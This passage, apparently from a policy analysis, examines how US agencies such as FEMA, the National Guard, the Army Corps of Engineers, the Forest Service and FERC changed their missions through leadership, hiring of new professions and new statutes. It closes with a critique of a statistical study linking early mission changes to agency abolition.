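| Daily tasks | Split between national security and disaster relief | Mostly natural disasters | Still mostly natural disasters, with some added work on terrorism |
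| Professions | 1,900 of 3,000 full-time staff hold security clearances | Far fewer clearances; more influence for emergency managers | Experienced staff leave |
| Money | 27% for national security, relief fund excluded | $196 million moves to disaster and all-hazards work | New money mostly for terrorism, some of it outside FEMA |
| Promotion | Many political appointees in senior posts | Emergency managers among the top deputies | Directors from outside emergency management |
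| Decisions | Aid often waits for a state's request | Supplies leave before a storm | All-hazards plan survives, but changes need more approvals |

FEMA's change under Witt passes most of the tests, although Roberts gives no full count of occupations, while its later turn to terrorism fails most of them. Witt's successors largely kept his choice of mission, and in a 2006 statute quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform, Congress made protecting the country from "all hazards" FEMA's primary mission. But FEMA lost its access to the president and many of the people who knew how to do the work. Whether it should leave the Department of Homeland Security was still an open question when its former heads discussed it with the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

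Katrina was far larger than anything FEMA faced under Witt, so nobody can know how his FEMA would have coped. The Cato Institute, which favors smaller government, argues that no reform can fix FEMA because the federal government lacks the information and incentives to coordinate relief. This argument explains FEMA's response to Katrina better than it explains the change in 1993, when the agency began to act sooner with mostly the same staff and much the same legal authority.

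### How the National Guard bargained over new demands

A director has limited power to change an agency without the legislature, and agency heads often have to negotiate for new powers. In *Providing for the Common Defense*, a doctoral dissertation, Griswold (2012), an Army officer, studied how they do this by following a single agency, the National Guard, through four new demands: the unrest of the 1960s and 1970s, the War on Drugs, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. The Guard is a part-time military force that governors use at home and the president can send abroad.

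Griswold studied what he calls strategic adaptation, in which an agency's heads reorganize it and bargain with Congress and the executive branch to change the rules that govern it. For each demand, he judged whether the Guard had gained or lost autonomy, reputation and prospects of survival. He counted projects that the Guard began without orders as one sign of autonomy. He judged reputation from hearings, press coverage and outside reviews, and survival from budgets and whether the Guard's preferences had become law. The judgments are his alone, based on documents and interviews, and he concedes that he had no precise measures.

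| Demand | Autonomy | Reputation | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest, 1960s and 1970s | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| War on Drugs | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| September 11 attacks | Held | Rose | Held |
| Hurricane Katrina | Rose | Held | Held |

The Guard's worst result came when its leaders did not bargain. Inquiries into the Watts and Detroit riots recommended changes that the Guard still had not made by 1970, when Guardsmen shot and killed four students at Kent State University. In the drug war, Guard commanders from the border states and the Guard's lobbying association wrote their own plan to support the police, and Congress adopted it although the Pentagon wanted to stay out. After Katrina, the Guard's chief became a four-star general and, at the end of 2011, gained a seat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff over the objections of its existing members.

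Griswold found that allies helped a great deal and expertise helped less than he had expected. Long tenure also helped, because bargaining depends on people who know each other. State Guard commanders routinely outlast the governors who appoint them, and some serve more than a decade. Political appointees typically leave after two to four years, and directors of the US Commerce Department's AI testing center have left sooner than that.

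The Guard's success is only limited evidence that leaders can change a mission. Griswold measured what the Guard gained for itself. After September 11, its leaders used their influence to keep its two traditional roles and resisted a commission's proposal to concentrate on homeland security. By the five tests, their response is closer to absorption than redefinition. The Guard also has members in nearly every congressional district, which gives it support that few agencies can match. Griswold quotes later work by Roberts, who called reputation "an unstable source of autonomy" because it leaves an agency vulnerable when political priorities change.

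### Separating the leader from the crisis

People write more about leaders who succeed. Giuffrida ran FEMA with as much ambition as Witt, but he rarely appears in accounts of bureaucratic leadership. Robert Bryant's 1998 counterterrorism plan for the FBI was clear and mostly correct, but the field offices largely ignored it. Carpenter partly guards against this bias toward successes by including the Interior Department as a failure. A fairer sample would include every new agency head over some period.

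Witt also had advantages that Giuffrida lacked. Hurricane Andrew had discredited the old FEMA, the Cold War was over, and the committees that oversaw civil defense had lost interest in it. The academy had written the plan, and Senator Barbara Mikulski had put most of it into a bill. The bill died in committee, but Congress might have imposed many of the same changes if Witt had done nothing. Andrew may even be the reason FEMA got a good director, because Clinton had seen the hurricane hurt his predecessor politically and had good reason to choose someone competent. In that case, Witt's appointment was one of the ways the disaster changed FEMA, and it makes little sense to separate his effect from the disaster's. Mueller's effect on the FBI in his first years is also hard to separate from that of the September 11 attacks.

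Hurricane Hugo is a rough comparison. It embarrassed FEMA in 1989, but no director like Witt followed. FEMA learned enough to send communications equipment to Florida before Andrew struck in 1992, but it kept its large security staff, and its response to Andrew still failed. This suggests that a crisis without the right leader isn't enough to change an agency, though Hugo was a smaller political shock and came before the Cold War had ended.

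Better evidence would come from changes of leader unrelated to an agency's performance, such as when a director dies or reaches the end of a fixed term. If staff and spending shift after such changes in agencies with no recent crisis, leaders have an effect of their own. Researchers could also study agencies that kept the same head through a crisis. State emergency agencies would be good cases, because one hurricane often hits several states with different directors. If all of the agencies shift money and staff in the same way, the storm is the more likely cause. Researchers would need to follow the agencies for years and include those that disappeared, since agencies that change before the law does are abolished more often.

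*Strengthening State Capacity*, a study of the US Post Office from 1875 to 1905, makes a similar comparison. Civil service reform reached city post offices gradually, so the researchers could compare reformed offices with those not yet reformed. The reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and had lower unit costs. The study is about hiring rules, not leaders, but new heads also arrive at an agency's regional offices at different times, so the same method could measure their effect.

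Within a single agency, the best sign of a leader's influence is a decision that nobody outside it was pressing for. Most of Witt's reorganization doesn't meet that test, because the academy had already recommended it. If the former civil defense official's account is right, the decision most clearly Witt's own was to turn down the training for terrorist attacks.

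## The view that hiring from new professions changes an agency

Some scholars look to hiring to explain why an agency's mission changes, because many employees stay for decades while directors usually leave within a few years. A dam-building agency whose planners are all civil engineers will probably keep proposing dams, whoever runs it. If it hires many biologists as planners, it may propose other things, even under a director who would rather build dams.

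Downs's theory implies that an agency needs a reason to hire people who don't share its goals. The best-studied reason is a legal duty to produce an analysis that the existing staff can't write. The US Congress created such a duty in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must describe the likely effects in an environmental impact statement. It must also let other agencies and the public comment, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

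### How new staff could alter a project

An agency that has to report on fish needs someone who can write the report, even if the agency doesn't care about fish and treats the report as useless paperwork. Civil engineers don't know how to write it. As Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* explains, the agency has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably value fish more than the engineers do and bring that view into its discussions.

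The scientists also have ties outside the agency. They may know biologists at the state wildlife department and hope to work there. If they sign a report that leaves out an obvious problem, other biologists will think less of them, and praise from an engineer won't make up for that.

Their influence depends a great deal on when they see a plan. Suppose engineers are choosing between two sites for a dam, and one site would flood the gravel where salmon spawn. A biologist who hears of this before work begins at either site can recommend the other one, and the engineers can easily follow that advice. The biologist can add that environmental groups are likely to find out about the gravel and sue. A year later, after the engineers have drilled test holes and a member of Congress has promised the dam to voters, the same advice would be harder to follow. If the engineers listen early, the published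 statement describes a dam that does modest harm to salmon, and no one outside the agency objects.

This makes the effect hard to measure. A researcher who counts canceled projects will miss projects that were changed instead, such as the dam that was moved. A statement reporting modest harm doesn't show that an agency listened to its biologists either, since an agency that ignored them could also report modest harm by not mentioning the gravel.

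Agencies can also change a project to avoid writing a full statement. Most federal actions never get one, and the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen, whose research Legal Planet cites, noted that this gives an agency a reason to reduce a project's harm until it no longer needs one. The biologists can help by working out which changes would reduce the harm enough. But an agency may also avoid a statement by dropping useful work, such as managing forests to lower the risk of fire.

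### The Army Corps of Engineers after NEPA

The Army Corps of Engineers is the main test of this view because it would have had to change so much. In the early 1970s, about 250 engineer officers directed a staff of 30,000, nearly all civilians, and most of the professionals were civil engineers. Andrews (1976), in *Agency Responses to NEPA*, put the Corps's 1971 budget at $1.3 billion, 60% of it for construction.

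The Corps accepted the new law quickly and asked Congress for money and staff to carry it out. Major General Frank Koisch, who directed its civil works, testified that economic development and the ratio of benefits to costs had until then been the "be-all-and-end-all". The Chief of Engineers, Frederick Clarke, created an outside Environmental Advisory Board in 1970. In November of that year, the Institute for Water Resources' *Environmental Guidelines for the Civil Works Program of the Corps of Engineers* (1970) announced a "redirection" of Corps policy.

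Announcements like these are weak evidence, but the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also hired environmental staff. In a Corps oral history, a retired employee recalled that the Sacramento District turned its recreation section into an environmental section in the early 1970s, staffed with wildlife biologists, archaeologists and recreation specialists. Another Corps account lists the environmental experts it employed in the years after NEPA, including biologists, wildlife managers, geologists and hydrologists. This list somewhat overstates the change, since an agency that builds dams needs geologists and hydrologists anyway.

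Whether these people altered projects is a separate question. In *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project* (1975), Randolph and Ortolano traced the history of one large California dam and found evidence linking particular changes in the project to the writing and review of its impact statement. But the Corps had begun adjusting the dam for wildlife well before NEPA. State and federal wildlife agencies had sent it recommendations from 1959 on, and Congress included some of them in a 1962 act. The planners then reserved 98,000 acre-feet of water in a normal year for fisheries downstream (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep). They also added land, partly to make up for habitat that the reservoir would flood. An agency of engineers could evidently accommodate fish to some extent if other agencies supplied the biological advice and Congress backed them.

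The best-known study of the Corps in this period is Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber's 1979 book for the Brookings Institution. *Future Infrastructure Responsibilities*, an MIT master's thesis (Johnson 1991), summarizes the book's five case studies. Mazmanian and Nienaber judged change by how each district office responded to social and environmental objections and how it carried out Clarke's 1970 order to bring the public into planning.

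Near St. Louis, the Corps planned a levee that would have opened flood-prone land to industry. Residents opposed the levee and sponsored their own studies, and after years of public meetings the state and local governments gave it up. In New Orleans, the Corps planned a shipping channel that would have cut a neighborhood in two and displaced several hundred families. It made little effort to consult the neighborhood during the 1960s, and in 1976 the executive branch sent it back to find another route. North of Berkeley, California, the local district worked with planners and environmental groups on flood control for two creeks and came up with a plan that everyone supported. Around Cleveland, the Corps proposed spraying treated wastewater on land outside the watershed. It held more than sixty meetings, but the idea disgusted the people who lived near the land, and local politicians chose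 the least effective option.

Johnson concluded that the Corps had moved from insisting on construction to offering the public a choice, though it wasted a lot of money in the process. The cases support this fairly well. They provide much less evidence about hiring, because in Johnson's summaries residents and politicians stop or reshape the projects, and biologists hardly appear. The district near Berkeley had also begun to consult the public well before Clarke ordered it to. And five disputed projects can't show how the Corps handled its hundreds of others.

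### The same law at other agencies

Andrews compared the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service, an Agriculture Department agency that helped farmers protect their land. It also built small dams and dug out or lined streams so that floodwater would drain faster. If the professions of an agency's staff determined how it behaves, the Soil Conservation Service should have responded to NEPA sooner than the Corps. Its professional staff already came from a mix of natural resource fields, and conservation was its stated purpose. Instead it requested no new staff or money for at least two years, and its policy was that NEPA "reinforces the mission of the Soil Conservation Service".

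The figures below all come from Andrews, who surveyed the field offices of both agencies in October 1971.

| | Army Corps of Engineers | Soil Conservation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 30,000 | 15,000, only some of them on water projects |
| Professional staff | Mainly civil engineers | A mix of resource specialists |
| Projects in the backlog when NEPA passed | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
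| Impact statements by the end of 1971 | 435 | 87 |
| NEPA lawsuits | At least 8 defeats by the end of 1971 | First suit in late 1971, about 6 by 1974 |
| Authorized projects affected in substance by NEPA | 6% | About 6% |
| Share of those that were only postponed | Over 60% | About two-thirds |

The last two rows are evidence against the view that writing statements changes decisions. Together they imply that each agency had canceled or significantly changed only about 2% of its authorized projects because of NEPA, although the Corps had written five times as many statements. But the survey came less than two years after the law took effect. Engineers had finished planning many of the projects by then, and any newly hired biologists had only just started work.

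The two agencies did diverge later. By fiscal 1974, the Corps was spending more than a third of its study funds on urban problems such as wastewater. In three places it proposed buying land on flood plains instead of building anything, and Congress approved. Meanwhile, the Soil Conservation Service told Congress each year that it had set a new record for building water projects.

Andrews attributed the difference partly to the agencies' size and freedom of action, and not to their objectives, which would lead one to expect the opposite. The Corps could take on many kinds of work in any congressional district, and it could hide the cost of environmental studies in the budgets of very large projects. The Soil Conservation Service could build only small projects, each with a local sponsor who had to agree to the plan. Andrews thought political pressure was also important. Environmental groups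 made the Corps a symbol of the destruction of nature, and its committees in Congress let it spend money on repairing its image. Few city dwellers had heard of the Soil Conservation Service, and its committees wanted it to keep draining land for farmers. Congress passed laws in 1972 and 1973 allowing the Service to do broader environmental work, but by the end of 1974 it had received neither the delegated authority nor the money to start.

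Between 1972 and 1974, after it lost a lawsuit and the traditionalist head of its watershed program retired, the Soil Conservation Service rewrote its goals and began ecological training for more than 400 people in key positions. It therefore changed at least partly by retraining its own staff, which the hiring view tends to overlook. Its earlier resistance also suggests a danger in giving a new problem to the agency that seems closest to it, because officials who believe they already do the work have little reason to hire anyone new for it.

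Serge Taylor compared the Corps with the Forest Service in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). According to Legal Planet, he found that the staff both agencies hired for environmental review brought in new perspectives. Both agencies had a dominant profession, engineers in the Corps and foresters in the Forest Service, and both had opponents willing to go to court.

*Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (Ackerman, 1990) describes the Forest Service after twenty years of NEPA. Ackerman, a lawyer who had worked there for ten years, reported that foresters had made up most of its professional staff until about 1970, but that by 1990 it also employed many wildlife biologists, landscape architects, sociologists, archaeologists and others. The agency had once written separate plans for each resource, such as timber or recreation, with little coordination, but by 1990 it generally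 wrote one plan for each forest.

This had other causes besides NEPA. The Forest Service had begun to pay more attention to recreation in the 1950s and 1960s, when more Americans started visiting the forests. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 then required a planning process that incorporated NEPA's procedures, and Ackerman found the effects of the two laws hard to tell apart.

Ackerman also noticed that NEPA works better on an agency that builds things than on one that manages land. If a biologist or a lawsuit delays a dam, the river stays as it was, but if someone delays a new forest plan, the Forest Service continues under the old one, with whatever logging that allows. Specialists who can threaten delay therefore have more bargaining power at the Corps than at the Forest Service.

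### Lawsuits as a rival explanation

Perhaps the new staff mattered little and the courts forced the agencies to change. Opponents sued the Corps under NEPA six times in the first eight months. In an early case, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Corps of Engineers* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971), a federal court in Arkansas stopped the Corps from going ahead with a dam on the Cossatot River because its two impact statements did not meet the law's requirements.

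Andrews's survey gives this explanation some support. Opponents had sued 27% of the responding Corps districts, and those districts had 55% of the projects that NEPA had affected, including every canceled one. Corps officials attributed nearly three-quarters of the changes to pressure from outside the federal government, such as public controversy, objections from state or local authorities, and court decisions.

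But people are more likely to sue over bad projects, and some bad projects would have failed anyway. The officials also seldom named a court decision as the reason for a significant change. In Andrews's figures, only 35% of the projects that the Corps had significantly changed, as opposed to canceling or postponing them, were in districts that opponents had sued, not much more than those districts' 27% share of the total. Lawsuits were associated with cancellation and delay, while most of the redesign happened in districts that hadn't been sued, and redesign is what we would expect staff biologists to produce. This doesn't rule out lawsuits as a cause, since a district might redesign a dam because its neighbor had just lost in court.

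The two causes are hard to separate in practice because each strengthens the other. Ackerman describes how the Forest Service often went ahead with timber sales in roadless forests despite dissent from its own staff and without the analysis that courts required. It picked areas where it hoped nobody would appeal, and if somebody did, it withdrew the sale to avoid almost certain defeat. The staff could not stop these sales by themselves, but outsiders could, often by using information that NEPA had made the Forest Service collect and publish and that its own specialists had helped to write.

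Andrews concluded that no agency had made a substantial effort to carry out NEPA without effective outside pressure. That seems right for the first five years, and it means that hiring isn't enough by itself. Hiring still matters, because an agency ordered by a judge to write a better environmental impact statement needs staff who can find out, for example, where salmon spawn. Comparing Corps districts that faced similar numbers of lawsuits but employed different numbers of biologists would help to settle how much lawsuits and hiring each contributed.

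### Managers who come from outside

A profession can also influence an agency through the person who runs it. Teodoro (2010), in *Contingent Professionalism*, surveyed the heads of water utilities about whether their utilities had adopted rates designed to make customers use less water. Water professionals knew of such rates, but not every utility had adopted them.

Teodoro argued that a profession's ideas spread mainly through managers who change employers. A utility that hires its top manager from elsewhere usually expects something new, and that manager has a reputation for innovation to live up to. A manager promoted from within has less to gain from changing the utility.

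The results fit this argument. The head's career path strongly predicted whether a utility had conservation rates, even after Teodoro accounted for climate and differences between institutions. Heads who were more involved in their profession were much more likely to have adopted the rates, but only if they had come from outside rather than being promoted from within. Belonging to a profession therefore isn't enough to make a manager act on its priorities.

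It is less certain that hiring an outsider causes the change, because a city council that already wants to save water may look for an outsider who will do it. Teodoro's theory partly allows for this, since it gives the outsider a mandate from the start. A new water rate is also a much smaller change than a new mission. Still, the finding complements Griswold's study of the National Guard, whose long-serving insiders mostly protected its existing work.

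### What specialists need to have influence

An agency needs enough specialists for the work it gives them. The Corps produced 435 statements in two years, and Andrews found that its headquarters passed along many extremely superficial ones instead of sending them back. A few biologists with a quota of reports won't have much time to argue about where to put a dam. No study here gives a minimum number of specialists, and a minimum would be hardest to reach in a field with few trained people, such as AI alignment.

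The specialists also need a role in the decision. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 16 people who had worked on cost-benefit analysis and 16 who had worked on environmental assessment. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. Shapiro found that where an agency places its analysts affects how it carries out the analysis. At the Forest Service, the new professions were well established after forty years of NEPA, but the people with authority still had different priorities. Stern et al. (2010) found that members of the teams that did most of the daily NEPA work put more emphasis on reducing environmental and social harm than other staff did. The line officers, who typically made the final decision, put the least emphasis on it and cared most about efficiency.

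Promoting people from the new professions might close that gap, but agencies didn't always do so. One interviewee in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history remembered that the Corps brought biologists and chemists into its water quality work, but people trained in hydrology usually ended up in charge of it. The interviewee thought the newcomers were good at technical work but not at operations. That may be true, though members of an established profession often think this of newcomers. The FBI's analysts faced a similar barrier.

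Finally, someone outside the agency has to be able to enforce the requirement. Clarke's Environmental Advisory Board could advise the Corps but not compel it to act, and the board's independence seems to have faded. In the Corps' *Engineer Memoirs*, a former official recalls that the first members were leaders of the environmental movement and that more of the later ones represented the "status quo". The board eventually became a subcommittee of the Army Science Board, according to the Corps' *Environmental Advisory Board* page. Groups with their own lawyers were harder to ignore, but they could afford to fight only some projects. Andrews also expected lawsuits to become less effective once agencies learned to write statements that would satisfy a judge.

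### Whether the change at the Corps lasted

After 25 years, the Council on Environmental Quality (1997) called NEPA a success because it had made agencies "take a hard look" at the consequences of their actions and had involved the public. The council oversees the law, so it has an interest in the law's reputation. An agency could also take a hard look at the consequences of a dam and still build the same dam.

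Spending at the Corps suggests that it added environmental work and gave up little of its old work. Johnson reports that the Corps expected to spend over $3.3 billion on infrastructure in fiscal 1991, and that Congress had authorized more than $1 billion on top of that for purely environmental work, some of it for the military. The environmental sum is large for a new task, but it doesn't pass the money test because spending on civil works had also risen during the 1980s.

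In 2005 levees that the Corps had built around New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina. Congress later ordered it to accept independent review of its projects, have experts check their safety, and do more to make up for the environmental damage they cause. These duties took effect at once. In November 2009, almost two years later, lawmakers complained to the Army that "little progress has been made", in a letter quoted in Legal Planet's *Can You Teach an Old Corps New Tricks?*

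Critics of the Corps can easily read too much into this letter, which is a complaint from politicians about a two-year period. The levees were a failure of engineering, which was always the Corps's main business, so they are little evidence of its biologists' standing. The delay in making up for environmental damage is better evidence. The Corps had employed environmental specialists for more than thirty years by then, and if they had held much authority, a rule of this kind should have been among the easier ones to adopt. Still, slow compliance with three reforms doesn't undo what had changed since 1970.

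The Legal Planet writer had met the head of the Corps, found him committed to change, and put part of the blame on Congress, whose members like to bring water projects home to their districts. Biologists at the Corps can improve a dam's design and sometimes persuade their colleagues not to build it, but they have no such influence over a committee chair who has promised voters a dam.

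## The view that change must be ordered by law

On this view, an agency does what its statutes require and reward, so a lasting change of mission has to begin with a new mandate, meaning a duty or power that a statute gives the agency. Biologists at the Corps can't overrule a committee chair, but Congress as a whole can, by passing a law. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, even after directors leave and disasters fade from the news, and outsiders can often sue an agency that ignores it.

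A new law isn't always necessary, since Witt had reorganized FEMA before Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act. But Witt wanted the change, and natural disasters were already part of FEMA's job. Change without a new law would be harder at an agency whose leaders and staff preferred to carry on as before.

### How a legislature steers an agency

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that punishing an agency after it disobeys Congress often fails, because correcting the agency usually takes a new law. Suppose the House wants a dam to release 10 cubic feet of water per second for fish, the Senate wants 20 and the president wants 30. They compromise on 20 but leave the exact figure to an agency. If the agency prefers 28, it can set 28, and the president will veto any bill to lower it.

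Legislators can avoid some of this by settling in advance how the agency makes decisions. They can require it to announce plans early, consult particular groups, collect certain evidence and give its reasons in writing. An early announcement lets the law's supporters complain while the agency can still change course. Congress doesn't need to know the right flow for every river if it can make sure the agency hears from people who do. NEPA's impact statements are one such procedure.

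McCubbins and colleagues open with the Clean Air Act. In 1970 Congress gave air pollution to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and let it write rules with few formal steps. In 1977, after long debate, Congress made the agency keep a fuller written record and state the basis for its decisions more clearly. The committee reports and floor debates suggest that legislators cared a great deal about these procedural details.

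The political scientist Terry Moe was more pessimistic. He argued in 1989 that opponents of a new duty help to write it, and that they "want structures that work against effective performance", as quoted in Wikisum's notes. They ask for appeals, delays and ways for politicians to interfere. Supporters know they may lose the next election, so they tie the agency down with detailed rules that its future enemies can't easily change, but these rules also get in the way of the agency's own staff. One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Labor unions burdened it with awkward rules meant to force it to act, and business won a fragmented structure as part of the compromise.

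Both theories imply that procedures matter, but they differ on whether a law is likely to achieve what its supporters hoped. Federal licensing of dams is a useful test, because the licensing agency had long put electricity first when Congress required it to consider fish.

### The 1986 law on dam licenses

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric dams that the federal government doesn't own. A 1920 law created its predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)*. A license can last up to 50 years, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act*, and the owner must then apply for a new one.

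FERC already had to consider the environment before 1986, but Biber reports that it prioritized approving and renewing licenses quickly. Its own culture and its congressional oversight committees both pushed it to do so. O'Connor's *Will the Commission's Hydropower Program Revive in the '90s* (1993) described the 66 years before the 1986 law as a time of "uncompromising authority" for the commission.

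In October 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act. A 1983 bill of the same name had dealt with whether publicly owned utilities should get preference when licenses came up for renewal. The final act also required FERC to give "equal consideration" to environmental aims when it licensed dams. FERC had to base its conditions for protecting fish and wildlife on the recommendations of state and federal wildlife agencies, and needed a legal reason to reject any of them.

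DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, studied whether the licenses changed. According to Biber's summary, they found that FERC consistently attached more environmental conditions to licenses after the act, and that the increase went along with more participation by wildlife agencies. They concluded that one agency can lobby another over its decisions. Congress gave a say to agencies that already cared about salmon, so it didn't have to persuade FERC's staff to care. FERC can reject a wildlife agency's advice, but it can't pass over the agency's biologists for promotion or bury them in paperwork, as happened to biologists at the Corps.

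Two other statistical studies also found that the law mattered. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 recommendations from wildlife agencies on 72 projects that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 act substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. In this rough comparison, the new law mattered more than the new political leadership. Kosnik's *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* used nearly 500 licenses from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences on FERC.

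This evidence doesn't prove that the act caused the whole change. The act applied to every dam at once, so no similar dams remained under the old rules for comparison. Wildlife agencies may also participate more when a dam does more harm, in which case FERC might have imposed more conditions anyway. DeShazo and Freeman left litigation out of their analysis, although the threat of a lawsuit could explain why FERC listened. Still, the studies used different methods and found change in the same direction.

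The effect on a single license could be small. According to the court's opinion in *State of California v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a 1992 case, FERC consulted the wildlife agencies, as the act required, and then raised one project's minimum flow from 5 to 7 cubic feet per second, less than the agencies had asked for. O'Connor nevertheless took the court's decision as an instruction to FERC to "come out of the 'wood shed'" and act as the central licensing authority again, so at least one critic thought the act had made FERC too timid.

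FERC also began to consider options that would cost a dam owner much more. For the Leaburg-Walterville projects in Oregon, its staff evaluated five alternatives to the owner's plan, according to the court in *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. One included every change the resource agencies had proposed, and another would have retired the projects. The Edwards Dam in Maine was removed in 1999. Widerschein (2019), in *Flowing Water, Flowing Costs*, calls it the first removed under FERC's asserted power to compel removal without compensation, a power that still raises unresolved legal questions.

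FERC therefore does fairly well on the decision test, but the studies provide no comparable evidence on its staff, spending or promotions. FERC's own people may have wanted much the same things as before and changed their decisions because the law and the wildlife agencies left them little choice. Even so, the fish would benefit as long as the outside pressure lasted.

### What "equal consideration" left open

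A duty to consider something is weaker than a duty to protect it. The D.C. Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court that hears many agency cases, held that environmental factors have no "preemptive force" in licensing. FERC still decides what is in the public interest, and it can reject a recommendation it finds inconsistent with the purposes of the Federal Power Act.

Some outside agencies can impose binding requirements as well as make recommendations. A training presentation from the Bureau of Land Management distinguishes recommendations from conditions that FERC must include in a license, such as those that protect certain federal lands or help fish get past a dam. Biber calls an agency with binding powers a "regulator" of the other agency. He expects regulators to achieve more than lobbyists, but also to cause more lawsuits and delay. FERC faces both kinds of pressure, so its record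 can't show how much a right to comment would achieve by itself.

Advice may also lose its effect over time. Biber points out that agencies may stop criticizing one another if doing so causes political trouble and changes little. He quotes the geographer Gilbert White, who wrote in 1972 that agencies reviewing each other's water projects had reached "accommodations that obscured or submerged the major points of difference".

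Courts can counter this, though slowly. In 2018, more than thirty years after the 1986 act, opponents of a license that FERC had issued to Alabama Power in 2013 got the D.C. Circuit to throw it out. Stanovsky, Gannett and Glick (2018), in *D.C. Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License*, report that FERC and the Fish and Wildlife Service had declined to count decades of past damage from power generation. FERC was still making the kind of mistake that the act's supporters had complained about.

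The other side had meanwhile gone back to Congress, much as Moe's theory would predict. A 2005 energy law gave dam owners and other parties new ways to contest the conditions that resource agencies set, as GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010) describes. Congress also does not always want what its own laws require. DeShazo and Freeman (2003), in *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power*, argue that members of an oversight committee sometimes push an agency away from what the majority enacted, and support this with a test on decisions by the Fish and Wildlife Service. The people who control an agency's budget may therefore want something different from what its new mandate requires.

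Long licenses add further delay. If FERC licensed a dam for 50 years in 1985, the owner may not have to seek renewal under the new standard until 2035.

### Whether agencies that change early are more likely to be abolished

Even if a law can change an agency, the agency might do better to change before Congress forces it to. *Does organizational adaptation really matter* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011. Downs and many others had assumed that agencies must adapt to survive, but organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations much as biologists study species, had argued that change is risky because supporters value an organization for being reliable.

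Boin and colleagues used the *U.S. Government Manual*, the official directory, to record every purpose that each agency added to or dropped from its description from one year to the next. Forty-two of the 142 agencies never changed their description, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. The researchers called a change proactive if it came one or two years before Congress passed a law affecting the agency, and reactive if it came one or two years after. They also found that 74 of the agencies had ended by the close of 2011.

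They report the results as hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that an existing agency will end in a given year. A hazard ratio of 2 means that this chance is twice as high for one group of agencies as for otherwise similar agencies. About 1.5% of the agency-years in the data, each of which is one agency in one year, ended in abolition. From that base rate, a ratio of 7.43 would raise an agency's chance of ending to about 11% a year, and a ratio of 0.12 would lower it to about 0.2%.

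Changing the mission statement had no significant effect in general, but the timing seemed to matter a lot. In the table below, the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, and the last two columns are estimates from the published averages and correlations.

| When the mission statement changed | Hazard ratio | 95% range | Agency-years | Abolitions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
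| Two years before a law | 4.06 | 1.6 to 10 | About 55 | About 5 |
| One year before a law | 7.43 | 3 to 17 | About 50 | About 5 |
| Same year as a law | 8.75 | 3 to 29 | About 35 | About 3 |
| One year after a law | 0.23 | 0.04 to 1.5 | About 40 | About 2 |
| Two years after a law | 0.12 | 0.01 to 1 | About 60 | About 1 |

The same-year figure comes from the model with two-year gaps. In the model with one-year gaps it is 3.58.

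Boin and colleagues conclude that waiting for a clear order from the legislature may be best for an agency's survival. They suggest that changing early draws political attention to a mission nobody had questioned and makes the agency look as if it has problems. Reorganizing is also expensive, so sensible agencies do it only when they must.

This conclusion depends on a few cases. For the changes made one year before a law, we can estimate how many agency-years had both a proactive change and an abolition. The share equals the product of the two averages, plus the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations:

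0.015 × 0.010 + 0.07 × 0.121 × 0.100 ≈ 0.0010

Over 4,885 agency-years, that comes to about five abolitions. If early change and abolition were unrelated, we would expect less than one. Five is probably too many to be luck, but with so few, two or three unusual agencies could account for much of the result.

The definition of proactive change is a bigger problem, because a change counts as proactive only if a law followed it. Suppose ten agencies change their missions early. Nine do well, and Congress leaves them alone. The tenth does badly, and a year later Congress passes a law in response. Only the tenth counts as proactive, so early change looks dangerous even though nine of the ten agencies did well. Boin and colleagues also don't explain whether the law that closed an agency could itself count as the law that followed the change. If it could, some of the link between early change and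 abolition would be automatic.

Agencies may also change early because they are already in trouble. A director who expects Congress to close the agency has reason to look for a new purpose. In that case the danger causes the change, just as illness sends people to the hospital, where they are more likely to die than people who stay at home. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support directly. They added indicators for an unfriendly president and an unfriendly majority in Congress, which lowered the two-year ratio only to 3.15, but an agency can lose political support without any change of party.

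The benefit of waiting is even less certain. Agencies were abolished in about two of the roughly 40 agency-years with a change one year after a law. That is around 5%, well above the average of 1.5%, although the model's ratio of 0.23 implies a lower risk. For changes two years after a law, the raw rate is close to average. Waiting appears protective only after the model adjusts for other factors, including the other kinds of timing. These kinds of timing overlap a good deal, since an agency that Congress affects often may fall into several rows of the table at once.

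The published correlations also don't fit the definitions well. If an agency changed its statement in the same year as a law, that year should never count as a year without a change. Yet the correlation between the two categories is only −0.05, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the years with same-year changes were also counted as years without a change. The researchers may have shifted some variables by a year, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact ratios.

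Even if the coding were perfect, a new mission statement would be poor evidence that an agency has redefined its mission. Agencies wrote the descriptions themselves, and Boin and colleagues concede that the wording may mask what an organization actually does. An agency could also move half its staff to new work without changing its statement, if the statement was broad enough to cover both the old work and the new.

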